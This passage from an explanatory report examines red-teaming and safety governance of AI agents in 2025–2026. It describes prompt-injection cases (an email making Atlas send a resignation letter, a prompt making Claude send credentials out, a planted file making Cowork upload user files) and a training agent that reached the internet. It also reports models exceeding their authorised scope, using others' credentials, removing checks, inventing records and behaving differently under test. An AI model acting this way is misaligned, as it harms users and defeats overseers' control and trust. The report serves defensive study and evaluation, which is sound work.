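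| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is in percentage points, from an average of 89% to 42%. The results were very uneven. Beam Search stopped working on the calendar, while TAP lost only about five points there. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the protection carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

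The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack, and they think this offset some of the improvement. They tested both models without the safeguards that surround the public product.

Google found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5 after this training, citing a score that matched other leading models' on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. That score is reassuring about ordinary chat, but it is weak evidence of whether the model still follows legitimate requests in a user's email. The tests also used the same attack methods as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a new method. Adaptive attacks still worked in Google's later tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but those tests differ too much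 from these to measure progress between the two models.

In December 2025, OpenAI shipped a retrained model to Atlas, its browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Atlas had launched in October, and users soon posted successful prompt injections, including one that hid a copy-to-clipboard action in a button, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the December update.

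OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker. The attacker could try an injection on a simulated browser agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before submitting it. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning. In one of its attacks, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter on the user's behalf.

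OpenAI trained a new model against attacks of this kind, rolled it out to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. But it gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. Its more recent figures, such as the 0.21% success rate of indirect injections against GPT-6 Astra, cover models rather than the browser.

### What limits achieved in Claude Code

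Claude Code at first relied on permission prompts, and users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic also saw the approval fatigue that NVIDIA warns about, though users were not necessarily careless, since most requests may well have been harmless.

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025). With the sandbox on, the agent can read files and can write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but that figure measures interruptions rather than security, and Anthropic gives no attack success rates with and without the sandbox.

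Anthropic later added Auto mode, whose classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore describes the classifier as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. Anthropic now documents several degrees of isolation, from a sandbox around individual commands to a separate virtual machine.

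A red-team exercise in February 2026 showed what this isolation is meant to prevent. A researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

Anthropic's classifiers and training are meant to catch actions that conflict with what the user wants. Here the user had entered the instructions, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would stop such an attack. The sandbox described above would let the agent read the credentials unless somebody restricted access to them, but the network block would prevent the agent from sending them out. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the 25 attempts with these limits in place.

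Reporting this finding created a risk of its own, because staff shared the working prompt in Slack, which some of Anthropic's internal agents read. After somebody pointed this out, the team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Another finding, from outside Anthropic, showed that a network limit can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it needs them to work. An attacker planted a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

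In response, Anthropic added a component inside the virtual machine that checks traffic to Anthropic's servers and accepts only the current session's credentials. The attacker's key no longer works, whatever the planted text contains. Anthropic now thinks of each approved address as permission to use every function available there, which describes the risk better.

Fixes can also create problems for defenders. Companies often run software that monitors their computers for signs of an attack, but this software couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

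### The argument for controls outside the model

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarises the company's position as favouring deterministic limits over reliance on permission prompts and safeguards in the model. NVIDIA gives much the same advice. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text from a stranger can steer the model.
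2. Training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
3. The agent has more authority than the person who wrote the text.
4. So the limits on what the agent can do must hold whatever the model decides.

Planted instructions can still steer newer models, though rarely. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A useful coding agent can't ignore all text from strangers, because to install a library it has to follow the library's installation steps. It must therefore judge which instructions serve the user. The AI Now Institute's attack on library reviews succeeded because a harmful step looked like a helpful one.

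Training might make the risk small enough to accept, since people already use browsers that contain undiscovered flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. This proves that an attack exists, but not that an attacker could find it or fit it into an email.

Scale is a more practical concern. If an attacker sent one injection to each of a million users and 0.21% worked, about 2,100 people would be affected. That might be tolerable if the attack only gave them a misleading summary, but not if it stole their email. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to focus on reducing the impact of such attacks, according to Tech Digest.

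An agent usually has more authority than the person whose text it reads when that person is a stranger writing an email or a bug report. The malicious library in NVIDIA's test was an exception, because its code could already run on the programmer's machine. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the instructions came through an employee who was entitled to use the credentials. The argument as stated doesn't cover that case, but a network limit would still have helped. This suggests that outside controls protect against mistakes by authorised users as well as prompt injection.

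Some hard limits make agents less useful. Atlas has a logged-out mode that protects the user's accounts by keeping the agent out of them, but the agent then can't answer the user's mail. Claude Code's sandbox made the agent more useful by letting it do more without asking. The effect of a limit depends on whether the task needs the forbidden action. An agent fixing a bug rarely needs to contact an unknown server, while an agent that answers mail has to send messages.

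Controls outside the model can fail too, as the Cowork upload and the harness flaws presented at Black Hat showed. Anthropic found that well-tested standard components held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. Claude Code also has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get that process to run a command without the sandbox, so this limit still depends partly on what the model decides. But once engineers have corrected a fixed rule, rewording the attack doesn't help. Patches of this kind closed several of the Black Hat flaws.

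The model still needs training even if the limits hold, because a limit can't separate good and bad uses of an action that the user sometimes wants. The Atlas user wanted the agent to write an email reply, and it is hard to design a rule that allows that reply but blocks a resignation letter. Asking the user to confirm would help if the user read the message. Otherwise the model has to recognise that the user didn't ask for a resignation letter.

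Google's results also support using several layers of defense. The calendar attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 when its training was the only defense. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, cut the success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With both the training and the warning, the rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%, somewhat lower than the roughly 10% expected if the two worked independently.

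However, the warning is also text that the model reads, so this is evidence for layering defenses, not for putting controls outside the model. The warning could also stop users from sharing information they mean to share. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works well only against simple attacks like the ones they tried, which need a single tool call. They recommend combining training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component of a larger system.

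The argument is a good reason to put hard limits on actions that could do serious damage and that the task doesn't need, such as sending credentials to an unknown server. It is much weaker for everyday actions like replying to an email, where too strict a limit would stop the agent from doing its job.

### When the organisation doesn't want the finding

This process depends on the organisation wanting to fix the flaw. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in technology companies, universities and government projects in China, and many described employers who resisted or diluted findings.

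Timing caused much of the resistance. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean rebuilding part of the product and missing a deadline. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester's team got weather prediction software to produce false disaster reports, which managers found entertaining enough to consider using for promotion. The team then reached the system behind the software and paused the sensors that fed it. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which was in the system's basic design. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. They may have called this accepting the risk, but it also kept anyone from learning how large the risk was.

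Some organisations weakened the testing without openly opposing it. One interviewee said that testers who worked closely with developers tended to look for flaws where the developers expected them. Another said his manager told the team to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed the flaws they exploited. Following that advice would mean skipping the retest that checks whether the engineers had fixed them.

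Ren and colleagues use the word "mediocracy" for organisations that do only enough to satisfy a regulator. One government project gave its testers a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and asked them to check whether the chatbot would repeat any. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". Red teams also had little power to object, and one government project had six junior testers to seventeen senior engineers.

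In one positive account, a team testing an AI therapy product arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress.

The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it can't show how often. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals. More than half of them had under a year of red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers. Most of the accounts also come from testers, and managers may have had reasons for stopping a test that the testers didn't know about.

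Some of these results probably depend on the setting. Official lists of sensitive terms reflect Chinese regulation, and a small company catching up with its rivals faces different pressures than Google or Anthropic does. Conflict over findings that arrive late and are expensive to fix is probably more general. The Defense Science Board described similar trouble among American military red teams in 2003. Cobalt's customers also left most of the serious findings in their AI applications unresolved, although it's unclear whether they resisted the findings or found them hard to fix.

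Ren and colleagues recommend bringing red teams in early, before a company has spent so much on a design that changing it seems unthinkable. The interviews suggest this could help, but the study didn't compare projects that tested early with those that tested late.

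## How findings affect training and release decisions

Engineers can usually fix a problem that a red team finds without changing the plans for the whole model. But some results lead a developer to ask whether it should release the model, or even continue training it. The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict who may use it or what it will do, delay its release, or stop developing it.

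Training and release decisions draw on three kinds of evidence. Red-team results show how well safeguards held under attack, capability evaluations show what the model can do, and incidents show what it did when things went wrong. A capability result can justify a restriction even if no safeguard has failed, because a model that can break into well-defended companies needs much better safeguards than one that can't.

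### Thresholds set in advance

A developer can decide before training a model which results would require stronger safeguards. Deciding this fairly is harder once the developer has an expensive finished model and a launch date. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments in companies' own policies, along with an intention to test a model's full capabilities. Without such testing, a company could keep a model's results below a threshold by using poor tools.

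OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. When a model reaches either threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough and approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

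Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, ASL-4, by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" of the original commitment. A threshold offers little protection if the company can change it before a model reaches it, though revising a policy is reasonable when testers learn more.

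Twelve companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, have published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and notes that new laws increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and EU law, covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, but only some risks from internal use. This gap is serious because the model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release.

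### OpenAI's reviews from research to release

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described its process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. In the table, "alignment" means training the model to behave as its developer intends.

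| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence OpenAI gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Attacks on the isolation, and monitoring of all the model's activity |
| Internal use | The internet, staff chat, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests for bypassing restrictions, and replays of past coding sessions |
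| Outside use | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | Automated attacks, outside tests of the most capable models, and alerts from internal use |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It continually has groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the isolation boundaries. These tests can find gaps that people would miss, but a failed attempt only shows that those models didn't get out, and the next model may be more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a partial solution in which saved versions of the model still in training act as the attackers, once a safety analysis has cleared this.

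According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI said in August that staff should pause any activity that seemed to cross a critical security boundary if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

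OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed would have made little difference in September if staff needed two hours to decide to give the order. OpenAI also says its systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, which would avoid that delay because staff don't have to give an order.

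OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument about risk in which evidence supports each claim. A safety case might claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. The evidence could include a list of every service the model can contact and the results of attacks on each. A reviewer who found a service missing from the list could reject the claim, even if the listed services had withstood the attacks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

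A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens and blocking further progress when the rate passes a set threshold. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models. But the study covered only one kind of behaviour, and a model could hide another kind when it notices a test.

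### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that internal evaluations suggested the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. These measures followed both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so they can't be attributed to a test result alone.

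OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later with its cyber functions restricted. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities.

OpenAI restricted access to the full version of Astra mainly because of a capability evaluation, judging the model too good at attacking computers to release in full to everyone. Testing whether the public version's safeguards can withstand attack is a separate job for red teams, and outsiders can do it using the public version. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks are independent evidence of what Astra can do with its classifiers off, but those results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

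On the same day, news broke that OpenAI was holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria (Exame (2026)). These accounts are consistent, and they concern what the model did on its own initiative rather than how well it resisted hostile users.

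OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-6.2 models check whether agents bypass explicit denials or attack systems outside their task, the kind of failure reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, and they can't produce those results alone because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

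### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described several delays in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Some news reports merged them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks apply to training.

Anthropic moved its next frontier model's pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic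 may extend the delay in January, but that smaller research projects are continuing.

Anthropic paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for models that capable. It also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so neither measure was a general halt.

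The table compares these decisions with OpenAI's.

| Decision in 2026 | Company's stated reason | Kind of evidence | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | The model reached Critical | Capability evaluation | Refusals by the public version, and AISI's own tests |
| OpenAI stops work on its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training got online | Incident | OpenAI's own account |
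| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour, and more time to meet safety criteria | Internal tests of behaviour | No release, then a successor |
| Anthropic pauses some general releases | Misuse classifiers below its standard | Assessment of safeguards | Which models customers can use |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a model | More testing and better monitoring | Continuing tests | Anthropic's own account |
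| Anthropic delays pre-training | A higher standard of security and alignment | None cited; a precaution | Anthropic's own account |

The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that delays can lose ground to its competitors, and its willingness to wait is some evidence that it takes the risk seriously. Anthropic was also under pressure from investors. It had just gone public on 19 November, and its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to about $1.3 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But outsiders can't tell whether pre-training would have started on time without the safety work, and a company may prefer to call an ordinary delay a precaution.

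### "We attacked it, it held, so it may be released"

Distillation means training a model on another model's output. A competitor or criminal who recovers a model's hidden reasoning can use it to copy the model's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered this reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time on average, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which had updated safeguards, 0.2% of the time.

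The argument holds only if the attackers tried hard enough. The 54.0% result is reassuring because it shows that OpenAI's attackers could beat a real system, which a test with no successes would not have shown. But outsiders can keep trying for months and may use methods that OpenAI's attackers lack. A low average can also hide one method that works much more often than the rest.

The testers also need realistic access. A test of a chatbot should include the tools and long sessions that its customers will have. If the concern is that a model might escape during training, the test has to cover everything in the training environment. In July, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet, so a test that examined only the sandbox could have missed that route. OpenAI now recommends attacking every service that a model might access.

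Even a hard, realistic test can address the wrong threat. The 0.2% figure covers only stolen reasoning and doesn't measure whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra might have resisted every hostile user and still been unfit for release. OpenAI looks for threats it hasn't already listed by using auditor agents, which vary a model's tasks and surroundings to see how it might misbehave. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns some of these discoveries into fixed tests, but it can't know how many problems remain undiscovered.

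The last premise, honest reporting, is the hardest for an outsider to check. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a voluntary policy on disclosing misbehaviour, with six reports covering the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

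In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The state may count incidents differently from OpenAI, so the gap between OpenAI's six published cases and the state's 80 doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything. But it is a good reason not to treat a company's published cases as a complete count.

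Even if all four premises hold, the company still has to decide how much remaining risk to accept, which an attack test can't determine. A passed test also becomes less relevant whenever the company adds a tool or changes the harness.

The argument supports a limited release much better than an irreversible one. A company that gives a model to a small group and watches closely can withdraw access when something goes wrong, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Keeping a model in-house isn't automatically safe either, as Anthropic pointed out to Axios and the July break-in showed.

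### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works within a company for weeks or months, with access to material that the public doesn't see. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, promising "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations:

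- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire is studying models' internal workings during training.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Depending on the job, evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers. This access could help them check each premise of the argument for release. They can check how long the attackers tried, whether the test environment matched the real one, which threats nobody tested, and whether the published account matches the logs. METR has shown some independence, since its report on the Hugging Face incident differed from OpenAI's about why the agents attacked.

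Apollo's assignment resembles a review of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most for interpreting the second and third, because if a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts at subversion might only mean that the model had hidden them well.

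The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish claims that depend on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues ignored an alert, but the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim but not what the claim was.

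The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four organisations good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and President Trump. The limits may have been set in good faith, because a company has good reasons to protect trade secrets. But OpenAI chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work may improve the models more than it informs the public.

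Outside evaluations can also be honest without affecting decisions about training or release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would have "teeth", since companies could write reports that satisfy the rules but leave out what matters. Amodei's proposed legislation tries to address this by letting regulators block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. Evaluators' findings would then affect these decisions, if the regulator had enough expertise to understand them.

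Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That gives evaluators some time to report before a model influences the next one, but it is far shorter than Apollo's four-month assessment.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits that all developers would share (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. At the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the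 limits.

OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, though an embedded evaluator with access to the code and the models could.
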